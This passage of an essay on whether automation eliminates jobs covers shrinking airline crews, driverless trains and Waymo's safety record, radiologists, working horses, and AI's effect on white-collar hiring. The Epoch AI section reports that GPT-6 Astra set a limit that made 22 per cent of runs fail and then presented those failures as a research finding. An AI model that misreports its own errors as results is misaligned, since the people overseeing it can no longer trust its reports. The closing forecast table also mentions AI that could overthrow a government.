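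The history of the telephone suggests a weakness in dating automation by patents. Kogan and colleagues date a technology from the year of its patent and look at earnings over the next five years, or ten in some tests. Strowger received a patent in 1891, so this method would have measured harm to telephone operators during the 1890s, when AT&T was still hiring more of them. The method can detect harm from technologies that firms adopt quickly, but it may miss much of the harm from those that take decades to spread.

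## Pilots, drivers and radiologists: whether costly mistakes keep people in the job

People who think dangerous work is protected from automation often compare elevators with airliners. Both can largely run themselves, and passengers can't get out of either if something goes wrong. Building owners got rid of elevator operators, but airlines kept their pilots, supposedly because a mistake in an aircraft can kill hundreds of people.

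The comparison leaves out most of the people who used to work in the cockpit. In the 1940s a large airliner on a long route might carry a captain, a copilot, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Only the two pilots' jobs remain, although a mistake in any of the five could be fatal.

### How the crew shrank from five to two

Airline crews grew larger before they shrank. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf write in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981) that most American airliners had only one pilot in 1931. Two pilots became normal from 1933, when larger aircraft came into service. Pan American, which already carried mechanics to make repairs at remote stops, added flight engineers to its flying boats in 1935.

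The dates in the table are approximate, because airlines dropped each occupation at different times on different routes.

| Occupation | Main work | What replaced it | When it mostly disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sent and received messages in Morse code | Voice radio, which pilots used themselves | 1940s and 1950s |
| Navigator | Worked out the aircraft's position | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation | 1960s and 1970s |
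| Flight engineer | Watched and adjusted the engines, fuel and other systems | Automatic controls and electronic warning displays | From the 1980s |

An inertial navigation system measures an aircraft's accelerations from take-off onward and calculates its position from them. A navigator who got the position wrong over an ocean could cause the aircraft to run out of fuel, but the job still disappeared once instruments could do the same calculations. Bessen's count could not have included this loss, because the 1950 census counted pilots and navigators as one occupation.

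Flight engineers lasted longest, partly because the law required them. In 1948 regulators ruled that any airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds must carry one. The first big American passenger jets, the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, therefore entered service with at least three people in the cockpit. In 1965 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule for newer designs and asked instead whether the proposed crew could handle the workload. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 two years later.

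### Union resistance to two-pilot crews

Airlines could not always fly with two pilots, even when they had permission. United received its first 737 in February 1968 but had to fly the model with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The pilots' union, ALPA, wanted a third person in the cockpit, and federal arbitrators required one on United's 737s in 1970. A year later an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the same aircraft with two, because Aloha's routes in Hawaii had little traffic and good weather.

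Pilots at Wien, another American airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its 737 crews to two. The strike ended in 1979 after a board appointed by President Carter got the pilots to accept the smaller crew. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says that Boeing itself required three people on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy, but McLucas and colleagues say that the FAA certified the aircraft for two. Their account seems more reliable because they set out the official decisions year by year.

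The dispute reached a crisis in 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, to be flown by two pilots. President Reagan appointed McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and two other experts to review the decision. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, he appointed them after an agreement with the union averted a walkout.

### What the 1981 task force decided

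ALPA argued that a third person could look out for other aircraft, take on some of the work when the pilots were busy and help if one of them collapsed. It also doubted that the new automatic systems were as reliable as their makers claimed. Manufacturers replied that automation left a third person with little to do, and that a bored crew member might distract the pilots.

McLucas and colleagues compared the accident records of American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

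| Accident rate | Two in the crew | Three in the crew |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large difference in the first row comes mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which were unrelated to the number of people in the cockpit. None of the other differences was statistically significant. The crew-related rates point in opposite directions because flights with three-person crews were about twice as long. McLucas and colleagues prefer the rates per departure, since most accidents happen near airports.

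They concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe. The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that nobody could detect a difference. Only 74 of the accidents involved a crew mistake, and investigators had never considered whether another person would have prevented one.

Some evidence did favour the union. Three-person crews voluntarily reported near collisions, and in 37 per cent of the cases where somebody saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first. Two-person crews also more often reported flying at the wrong altitude. McLucas and colleagues gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them. They thought that pilots had too many distractions, but that airlines should remove these instead of adding a person to cope with them.

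Flight tests of the DC-9-80 had also lasted more than 1,000 hours, and the FAA took part in 40 per cent of them. In some tests, crews flew ordinary airline routes for three days in a row, on schedules close to the legal limit. ALPA objected that the pilots had made numerous errors even when they weren't very busy, and that the tests hadn't measured mental effort. McLucas and colleagues agreed with some of the criticism but said that no better method was generally accepted.

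They recommended against a third crew member for the DC-9-80 and the upcoming Boeing 757 and 767. Engineers already flying on older jets kept their jobs until airlines retired those aircraft, which took decades. Flying has become much safer since, although better engines, training and collision warnings would have made it safer with any size of crew.

McLucas and colleagues found that pilots who flew in crews of three tended to doubt that crews of two were as safe, while those used to crews of two saw no problem. This suggests that some of the resistance came from habit, but it doesn't mean the safety concerns were insincere. They also rejected the idea that the union cared only about jobs.

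### Why one pilot is a bigger step than two

Aircraft makers now want to reduce the crew again, at least for part of the flight. Airbus and Dassault have supported a proposal to let one pilot fly the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other rests. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports that the makers hope to ease pilot shortages and improve rest on long flights. The change would at first apply only to modern aircraft such as the Airbus A350. Flying with one pilot from take-off to landing would come later, if at all.

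The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned research on both ideas. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. It named five concerns:

- detecting that the pilot has become incapacitated
- fatigue and drowsiness
- sleep inertia, the grogginess of somebody who has just woken
- the loss of cross-checks between pilots
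- physiological needs, such as going to the toilet

Most of these are human weaknesses, and the second pilot is there partly to make up for them. An autopilot that flies perfectly doesn't solve the problem unless it can also detect that the pilot has fainted and either wake the other pilot in time or land the aircraft.

An invented example shows how much a second pilot reduces the risk. Suppose a pilot collapses on one flight in a million. If airlines made four million flights a year with one pilot each, about four aircraft a year would have nobody able to fly them. With two pilots whose illnesses were unrelated, both would collapse on the same flight about once in 250,000 years. The real benefit is smaller, because a bad meal or smoke in the cockpit can disable both pilots at once, but it is still very large.

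When cockpit crews shrank from three people to two, every essential task still had a human backup. With only one pilot, a machine or somebody on the ground must occasionally do the whole job, so flying with one pilot is technically quite close to flying with none.

EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It wants airlines to use new "smart cockpit" equipment with two pilots first and collect evidence that it improves safety. This is cautious, but the evidence will not cover lone pilots, who may behave differently from pilots with a colleague in the next seat. Regulators have no record for single-pilot airliners comparable to the more than 19 million departures by two-person crews that they could draw on in 1981. EASA is also preparing more specific requirements for AI in aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA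 Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

Regulators have some experience with single-pilot flying in smaller jets, and it hasn't encouraged them. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets that normally need two. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that the agency cited safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemptions' training conditions. Two industry groups asked the agency to publish its data, according to Ryan (2026), in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*. Poor training could explain some of the trouble, so the case is weak evidence of how safely a well-trained pilot could fly a modern airliner alone.

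Unions are resisting this reduction too. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign by pilots' unions to keep two pilots on every passenger flight. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, predicts that passengers "won't accept" losing the second pilot. He may be right, but passengers had little say when airlines removed the flight engineer, and most probably did not notice.

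### Trains without drivers

Mistakes on a crowded underground railway can also kill many people, yet some lines have run without drivers for decades. On London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, trains drove themselves between stations while an operator closed the doors and pressed the buttons to start. Elevator operators had done almost the same job under signal control. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, and by the end of 2012 Paris had converted its oldest line, which dates from 1900, to driverless trains.

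Engineers made driverless metros possible by controlling the track as much as by improving the train. Tunnels and platform doors keep people off the rails, so unexpected events are rare. Ordinary railways, with level crossings and animals on the line, mostly still have drivers. The possible death toll is similar, so drivers probably remain because the system would have to handle more situations and because old lines cost money to convert.

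### Driverless taxis and their safety record

Roads are much harder to control than tunnels, so driverless taxis are a stronger test. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week in the United States with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own comparison with human drivers over more than 270 million miles to the end of June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

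An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

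These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they drive. They say less about deaths, which are rare even with human drivers. American roads have a little over one death for every 100 million miles of driving. Even if Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash, the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials would give:

3 ÷ 270 million miles ≈ 1.1 per 100 million miles

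Driving 270 million miles without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that Waymo's death rate was no higher than roughly the human average. The large fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but doesn't measure it.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua about another limit, which is that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the miles come from a series of slightly different drivers. Reimer also objects to calling the cars autonomous, because remote staff help the cars when they run into trouble. Some of the driver's work has moved to an office, although presumably one person there can support many cars.

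### Why a good average didn't satisfy California

Waymo's cars had a weakness on freeways that its average safety figures did not show. The company began taking passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025, and it had used freeways in just five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Most of its safety record therefore probably comes from slower streets.

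In May 2026, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and made changes after its cars drove into roadworks. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that the company recalled its cars over this risk in June. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

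On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo again stopped freeway rides across the country. It then filed two more recalls (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*), which covered all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Such recalls usually involve new software, and Waymo was still developing the fix for closed lanes (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

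Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. California's decision still seems reasonable, although a driver with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes would be allowed to continue if only the average harm from errors mattered. People on foot work in closed lanes, so the next mistake could kill several of them, and the changes Waymo made after May hadn't worked. When a human driver ignores a police officer, the state can take away one licence, but the same fault in Waymo's shared software could affect thousands of cars.

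Passengers who switch to human drivers on the freeway because of the ban may also have crashes that a Waymo would have avoided. Nobody can tell whether these crashes outweigh the ban's benefit until Waymo has driven enough freeway miles, which it now can't do in California without a person at the wheel.

Proof of safety is therefore necessary but may not be enough, and deciding what to prove is part of the difficulty. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people before they can expand. Taken literally, that means at least ten times as safe. By Waymo's figures, its cars have a twentieth as many serious-injury crashes as people do, which exceeds that standard, but between a fifth and a sixth as many crashes causing any injury, which falls short of it. California instead asked that the cars reliably detect roadworks and emergency vehicles.

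Public fear explains very little of this. People were taking half a million rides a week when the state intervened, which suggests that many passengers accept an empty driver's seat, as nervous elevator passengers soon did. Liability hasn't kept drivers in these cars either. A victim can sue Waymo instead of a driver, and the company evidently accepts that risk.

### Radiologists and the third of the job that is reading scans

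Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of image analysis. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi in May 2026 that radiologists' employment had risen and that they earned about $500,000 a year in the United States.

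Todd's explanation is that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. They also explain results, coordinate with other hospital staff and decide whether a scan is good enough to trust. Todd estimates that AI raises their productivity by only 20 or 30 per cent, but gives no source for these figures.

The arithmetic shows how much protection the other tasks can give. If AI cuts the time spent on images by a share s, and images take a third of the working day, each radiologist can handle more patients by a factor of:

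1 ÷ (1 − s/3)

Todd's 20 per cent gain corresponds to AI saving half of the reading time. If AI did all the reading, the gain would be 50 per cent, and hospitals would need a third fewer radiologists for the same number of patients. The occupation would survive because of its other tasks, but hospitals would have to examine 50 per cent more patients to keep every radiologist employed.

So radiologists' other tasks don't explain why employment rose. Either demand for scans must have grown or AI must have taken over much less of the reading than Hinton expected, and probably both. Radiologists also differ from the average. Some work remotely and read scans all day, and they should be the first to lose work if software can read scans on its own.

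AI already interprets medical images without a specialist in a few narrow cases. In 2018 American regulators approved a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. It checks only for this damage, and a patient with a positive result still goes to an eye doctor. A general radiologist has to notice anything wrong in a scan, including problems nobody asked about.

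Breast screening has gone further towards replacing some of the radiologists' reading. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A large Swedish trial, whose first results appeared in 2023, used AI to identify low-risk images, which then went to a single radiologist. The number of readings fell by 44 per cent, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers as the usual pairs did. As in the cockpit, automation reduced the number of people checking each other's work but did not remove them all.

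Law and insurance protect radiologists' jobs more than drivers' jobs. A doctor normally has to sign the report, and patients can sue that doctor for missing a tumour. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, pays a separate fee for a doctor's interpretation of a scan, so a hospital that left the radiologist out could lose income even if the software made fewer mistakes. The hospital would also need an insurer willing to cover software that reads scans alone, which lacks the long claims history that insurers have for doctors.

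If a radiologist could legally sign off on twice as many scans after a quick check of each, hospitals could employ far fewer radiologists. It is hard to tell whether patients would mind, since many never meet the radiologist who reads their scan.

### Which causes of survival the evidence supports

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each cause has protected the job. "Machine errors" covers mistakes machines still make, including failures in rare situations.

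| Occupation | Machine errors | Other tasks | Law and liability | Public acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer, after 1965 | Weak | Weak | Weak in law, strong in union contracts | Weak |
| Airline pilot | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Unclear |
| Metro driver | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Taxi driver, where Waymo operates | Strong on freeways, weak on city streets | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
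| Radiologist | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Unclear |

The cockpit is the most useful comparison because mistakes were equally dangerous for everyone in it. If that danger were enough to protect a job, navigators and flight engineers would still have theirs. Pilots stayed because they could take over when equipment failed or something unexpected happened, and because each could replace the other. This favours the explanation that people keep a job while machines still fail at some essential part of it. Danger still matters, because even rare failures are unacceptable when they can be fatal.

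Rules that require a person to be present clearly delay automation. The weight rule kept flight engineers on large new aircraft for 17 years, and union agreements kept a third person on United's 737s for 13 years after the airline's first delivery. But regulators dropped the weight rule, and the unions eventually accepted smaller crews as their safety record grew. There is much less evidence that liability alone protects a job. Liability probably helps protect radiologists' jobs, but it didn't stop Waymo from removing the driver.

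Radiologists fit the argument about bundles of tasks better than the argument about costly mistakes. If reading scans were their whole job, a machine that read them more accurately would seriously threaten their jobs, however many lives depended on the result.

None of these cases yet shows whether people would insist on a human pilot or doctor after machines had become clearly safer at the whole job. Automatic systems can fly an airliner for most of a journey, but two pilots are there ready to step in, so the systems' safety record is partly due to them.

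## Whether AI will follow the historical pattern

Each machine that ended an earlier occupation did one kind of work. A telephone switch could connect calls but couldn't type letters, so a young woman who would once have become an operator could become a typist. ENIAC could do arithmetic but couldn't write its own programs. People stayed employed largely because they could move to work the new machine couldn't do.

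A system that can learn most tasks could break this pattern in two ways. It could take over every task in a job at about the same time, leaving none to keep the worker employed. It could also learn the new tasks that its own arrival creates. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* describes the usual cycle, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo formalised in 2019. Automation displaces workers from old tasks, and then new tasks that people do better than machines bring back demand for labour. In Autor's account, new tasks have usually gone to people because people can improvise before anybody has worked out a procedure. If AI could improvise as well and learn faster, employers would have no reason to give new tasks to people first.

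The economist Wassily Leontief made a similar argument in 1982, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss* (2016). He wrote that machines had once displaced human muscle but were now taking over the functions of the nervous system, so past experience was no longer a reliable guide. Computers did not cause large overall job losses in the next thirty years, which counts against his argument. But those computers mostly followed explicit rules, so they were a poor test of what happens when machines can learn.

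### The decline of working horses

Leontief often compared workers to horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he expected people to become less important in production, just as tractors had made farm horses less important and then replaced them all. Tim H, an economist who writes on the forum LessWrong, traces the comparison to 1966.

*Is technological unemployment inevitable* (Leontief, 1979) also uses horses to show why output per worker is an odd measure of productivity. If 100 horses bring in a harvest of 1,000 tons, and tractors then replace 90 of them without changing the harvest, output per horse rises from 10 tons to 100, although the remaining horses work no harder. Rising output per worker therefore does not prove that workers are becoming more valuable.

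Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on working horses in England. Their number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove machinery, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled canal boats and moved goods over short distances. The internal combustion engine could do those jobs too, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left. Their number fell by an average of at least 2 per cent a year, much more slowly than the number of elevator operators in New York later did.

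Until 1901, then, horses would have been a good example of how partial automation leaves jobs intact. People who study AI have revived the comparison for this reason. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a 1915 tractor sales booklet that said farmers would always need some horses for light jobs. A farming magazine that year predicted that tractors would spare horses the heavy work and keep them in better condition. This seemed right for a generation. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 per cent had a tractor and no horses. But tractors kept improving until horses had hardly any work left.

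Clark points out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it became too low to pay for the horse's feed. Slate Star Codex applies this to people by imagining an android that can do everything a person can, costs $10 to buy and takes $1 an hour to run. No employer would then pay a person much more than $1 an hour. More generally, if a machine costs m an hour and does k times as much work as a person, the most an employer would pay the person is:

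highest wage = m/k

A machine that costs $30 an hour and does the work of two people limits the wage for that work to $15 an hour. If the cost falls to $3 and the machine does the work of ten people, the limit is 30 cents. People could still find jobs at that wage but couldn't live on it. The limit applies only to tasks the machine can do, and only when there are enough machines for everybody who wants one. While machines are scarce, their owners will use them where the machines earn the most, and people can earn more than the limit elsewhere.

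### How people differ from horses

Unlike horses, people can own property, vote, learn new trades and buy what they help to produce, but not all of these abilities protect jobs.

People's ability to learn new trades has mattered most so far. Horses that lost their work pulling ploughs couldn't learn another trade. But this ability protects people only while there is useful work that they can learn and machines can't, and the two sides disagree about whether such work will remain.

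Unlike the horses that machines replaced, people can own property and vote, though these protect their incomes better than their jobs. People who own shares in the companies that make or use the machines can gain when machines replace workers, but many people own few shares or none. Voters can tax those companies or demand rules that keep people in certain jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a proposal from Gene Sperling, an adviser to three US presidents, to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

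Consumer preferences could also keep many people employed, because some customers will pay extra for a human nurse or teacher. However, passengers who missed their elevator operators didn't get them back. Some argue that companies can't replace their workers because nobody would be left to buy the products. This is less convincing, since the owners of the machines could spend the money instead, probably on different things.

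The fate of horses is a good reason not to assume that people will always have work just because they always have had it, but it is little help in predicting how people would live without work.

### The case for a slow change

Even if AI could eventually do most jobs, the change might be slow enough for people to adapt. Michael Webb, an economist who has worked at DeepMind and for the British government, made this case in *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, an interview with Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues (2023). Economists usually date the arrival of electricity to 1894 and of information technology to 1971. From those dates, both spread at almost the same speed and took about 30 years to reach 50 per cent adoption. Computers and software made up almost none of America's capital stock in 1970, about 2 per cent in 1990 and 8 per cent in 2000.

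Two technologies are a small sample, and the result depends on the chosen start date. Webb wasn't sure why economists use 1971. If AI arrived with ChatGPT in 2022, the same pace would put 50 per cent adoption in 2052, or in 2042 if we count from the 2012 advances in image recognition.

Slow adoption also lets employers cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Webb's example is McDonald's, where he says the average worker stays about six months. If the company automated everything, it could stop hiring and have almost no staff within a year. He thinks older workers in a town with one large employer are in much more danger. People who lose their jobs when a big plant closes usually find new ones, but often earn around 25 per cent less from then on.

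Farming is the largest example of people moving out of an occupation. According to Quartz, its share of American jobs fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to 16 per cent by 1945. The number of self-employed and family farm workers fell from 7.6 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000, or about 2.6 per cent a year. If people work for forty years, about 2.5 per cent retire each year, so retirements could account for almost all of a decline at this average pace if children didn't follow their parents into farming.

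But the decline wasn't that smooth. The number of farmers fell by nearly 6 per cent a year between 1950 and 1970, so many must have left before they retired. If AI shrank an occupation as much in ten years as farming shrank in fifty, the number of jobs would fall by about 12 per cent a year, and retirement would account for only about a fifth of the loss.

### New kinds of work since 1940

People who left farming needed other jobs, and many of these were new. Autor and three colleagues estimate that about six in ten Americans now do work that didn't exist in 1940, according to MIT News' *Most work is new work, long-term study of U.S. census data shows*. Bessen's count misses most of this change because it uses a few hundred broad categories, while Autor and colleagues used tens of thousands of job titles.

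The job titles come from an index that the Census Bureau compiles from what people write on their census forms. Autor and colleagues looked for titles that first entered the index in a given decade. "Engineers of computer applications" appeared in 1970 and "Technician, fingernail" in 2000. They then identified the new jobs linked to inventions by using software to compare census descriptions with patents. Other jobs came from changes in what people wanted, such as "Conference planners" in 1990.

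The Census Bureau adds a job title to its index only when enough people do the work, so the index can be decades late. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves aeroplane inventors on the 1910 census, but "Airplane designer" wasn't a recognised category until 1950. AI may already have created jobs that aren't in the index. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* (2026) warns that work created by new technologies can be hard to capture in official figures.

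The study is good evidence that predictions based only on existing jobs will miss a lot, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be enough new jobs in future. Some of the new job titles also describe work that is partly old. A solar electrician, for example, still does much of what other electricians do.

Another problem is that AI could eliminate jobs faster than new work has replaced them in the past. If new work came to make up 60 per cent of jobs over 78 years, it replaced old work at an average of about 1.2 per cent of jobs a year. If AI eliminated 5 per cent of jobs a year, new work would have to appear about four times as fast to replace them.

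New jobs haven't always suited the people who needed them. Between 1940 and 1980, many new jobs were middle-income factory and office jobs. Since then, most have been either highly paid professional work or lower-paid service work. According to Quartz, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that over the previous three decades, automation had displaced workers faster and new tasks had done less to restore demand for labour.

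Above all, the study covers a period when only people could do most new work. Customers may still want a human fingernail technician, but a company with a new kind of data to analyse could give the job straight to AI.

### Does AI take over tasks or whole jobs?

Much therefore depends on how many of a job's tasks AI can do at once. In the patent study by Liu and colleagues, when an occupation's average exposure to new technology was one standard deviation higher, its employment growth over the next decade was 11 to 13 percentage points lower. If the exposure was also one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, this reduction was 6 to 7 points smaller, or about half as large.

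An AI system that improved at nearly every task in an occupation would therefore remove much of the protection that workers had in the past. But these estimates compare occupations with each other, so they can't show what happens to total employment if AI affects almost every occupation at once. Tasks that involve dealing with other people may be safer, since Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between the exposure of such tasks and later job losses.

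Workers can gain or lose a great deal even if their occupation survives. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) simulates what happens when language models automate some office tasks. In the simulation, clerks who were especially good at processing records left for other occupations and took large pay cuts, while those who were better at dealing with customers stayed and earned more. People who had stayed out of these jobs because they were bad at the tasks AI took over gained the most. Freund and Mann estimated that a single task takes more than half of the worker's time in only 2 per cent of occupations, so few jobs would disappear if AI could do just one task.

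Epoch AI, an organisation that researches AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results as they would a human employee's work. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

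*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points between reports published about three weeks apart.

If a task had ten independent criteria and the model met each one 82 per cent of the time, it would meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time, so a score of 82 per cent doesn't mean that AI can do 82 per cent of the job. But Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This looks like the old pattern of partial automation, in which people hand over one task at a time, but it may be happening much faster.

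Programmers may be closer to having all their tasks automated. Latent Space, a publication for people who build software with AI, gave GPT-6 Astra every practical task its writers could think of and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer. The writers were enthusiasts with early access, not employers deciding whether to do without staff. Still, AI is likely to do well at software because software is unusually easy to test, much as arithmetic was easy to check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve famous problems in mathematics but can't replace his video editor.

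### The missing white-collar jobs

Employment figures show what employers are doing, but not always why. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the United States had 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have had if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, according to Irwin and Brown, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs.

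Employers created this gap mainly by hiring fewer people rather than by laying people off. The researchers suggest that AI is one cause but warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, so AI can hardly explain the earliest losses. The end of the hiring boom doesn't fully explain the gap either, since it should only have returned employment to its old trend, not taken it 1.5 million below.

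Job advertisements are slightly better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but it hardly changed in the broader economy. Interest rates affect every industry, so they don't easily explain this difference, although they may have hurt technology companies more than others.

Young workers in technology have fared particularly badly. In an analysis of more than 120,000 employees at large public technology companies, published by ABC 17 News, people aged 21 to 25 made up 15 per cent of the workforce in January 2023 but only 6.8 per cent in July 2025. A near-total stop in hiring at those ages could explain almost the whole fall without mass dismissals, because about half of any group aged 21 to 25 will be over 25 two and a half years later.

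Built In's *Can New Graduates Compete With AI?* cites a Stanford study of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations as further evidence that starting a career is getting harder. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as one in a major recession.

In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, gives two explanations for the shortage of entry-level jobs. The first is that employers expect AI to automate many jobs soon, so they see little reason to train new graduates now. The second is that the number of young people with degrees is growing faster than the number of jobs that require one. If the first explanation is right, employers are cutting jobs before AI can do them, whereas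 building owners kept their elevator operators until automatic elevators worked. Some of the lost jobs could return if AI automates less than employers expect.

The losses are also falling on different people than they did when AT&T automated its telephone exchanges. Older operators suffered most then, and later generations found other work because offices and restaurants still wanted beginners. AI may also affect many of the jobs people would turn to instead. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) counts nearly 11 million Americans without four-year degrees in highly exposed "gateway" jobs, which have traditionally led to better-paid ones. Almost half of the routes from gateway jobs to better-paid work are also highly exposed. Exposure means only that AI could do many of a job's tasks, so these figures measure risk and do not forecast losses.

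### Which delays AI could shorten

AI could avoid some of the delays that earlier machines faced. It doesn't need a new telephone exchange or elevator shaft at each site, because a company can use a model over its existing internet connection. The supplier can also improve the model for every customer at once. Small employers, such as a law firm with two partners, can rent the same model as large ones, so they don't have to wait until they have enough work to justify buying equipment, as rural telephone exchanges did.

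Preparing the work could be quicker too. A language model can attempt a task from a description and a few examples, without anybody dividing it into simple steps. It can also often use forms and programs designed for people, so a company may not have to change everything around it first, as AT&T had to. These advantages matter much less for physical work, where somebody has to build, deliver and maintain the robots.

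Laws and professional rules could still take years to change. In 2023 Webb thought language models were already good enough to prescribe some medicines, but doubted this would be legal even ten years later. His research found that exposure to AI was highest around the 88th percentile of pay, among people such as lawyers and accountants. Their professional bodies have a lot of influence over the rules, and he expects them to use that influence to slow AI down. The history of flight engineers suggests such rules can last over a decade but not forever.

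Questions of liability will probably also remain slow to settle, because insurers and courts need evidence from real cases, and faster software doesn't make rare accidents happen more often. People can also refuse to reorganise their work even when the technology is ready. Webb doubts that governments could make teachers use AI in a particular way, because teachers have so much control over their classrooms.

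### What informed people expect

Recent forecasts differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. The table gives five from autumn 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | One chance in three of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | More than a 50 per cent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
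| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | About a 20 per cent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029; full automation most likely around 2040 |
| McKinsey, consultancy | More US jobs created than automated over the next decade |

Christiano's forecast comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave theirs in a discussion published as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he thinks it is as likely to come before then as after.

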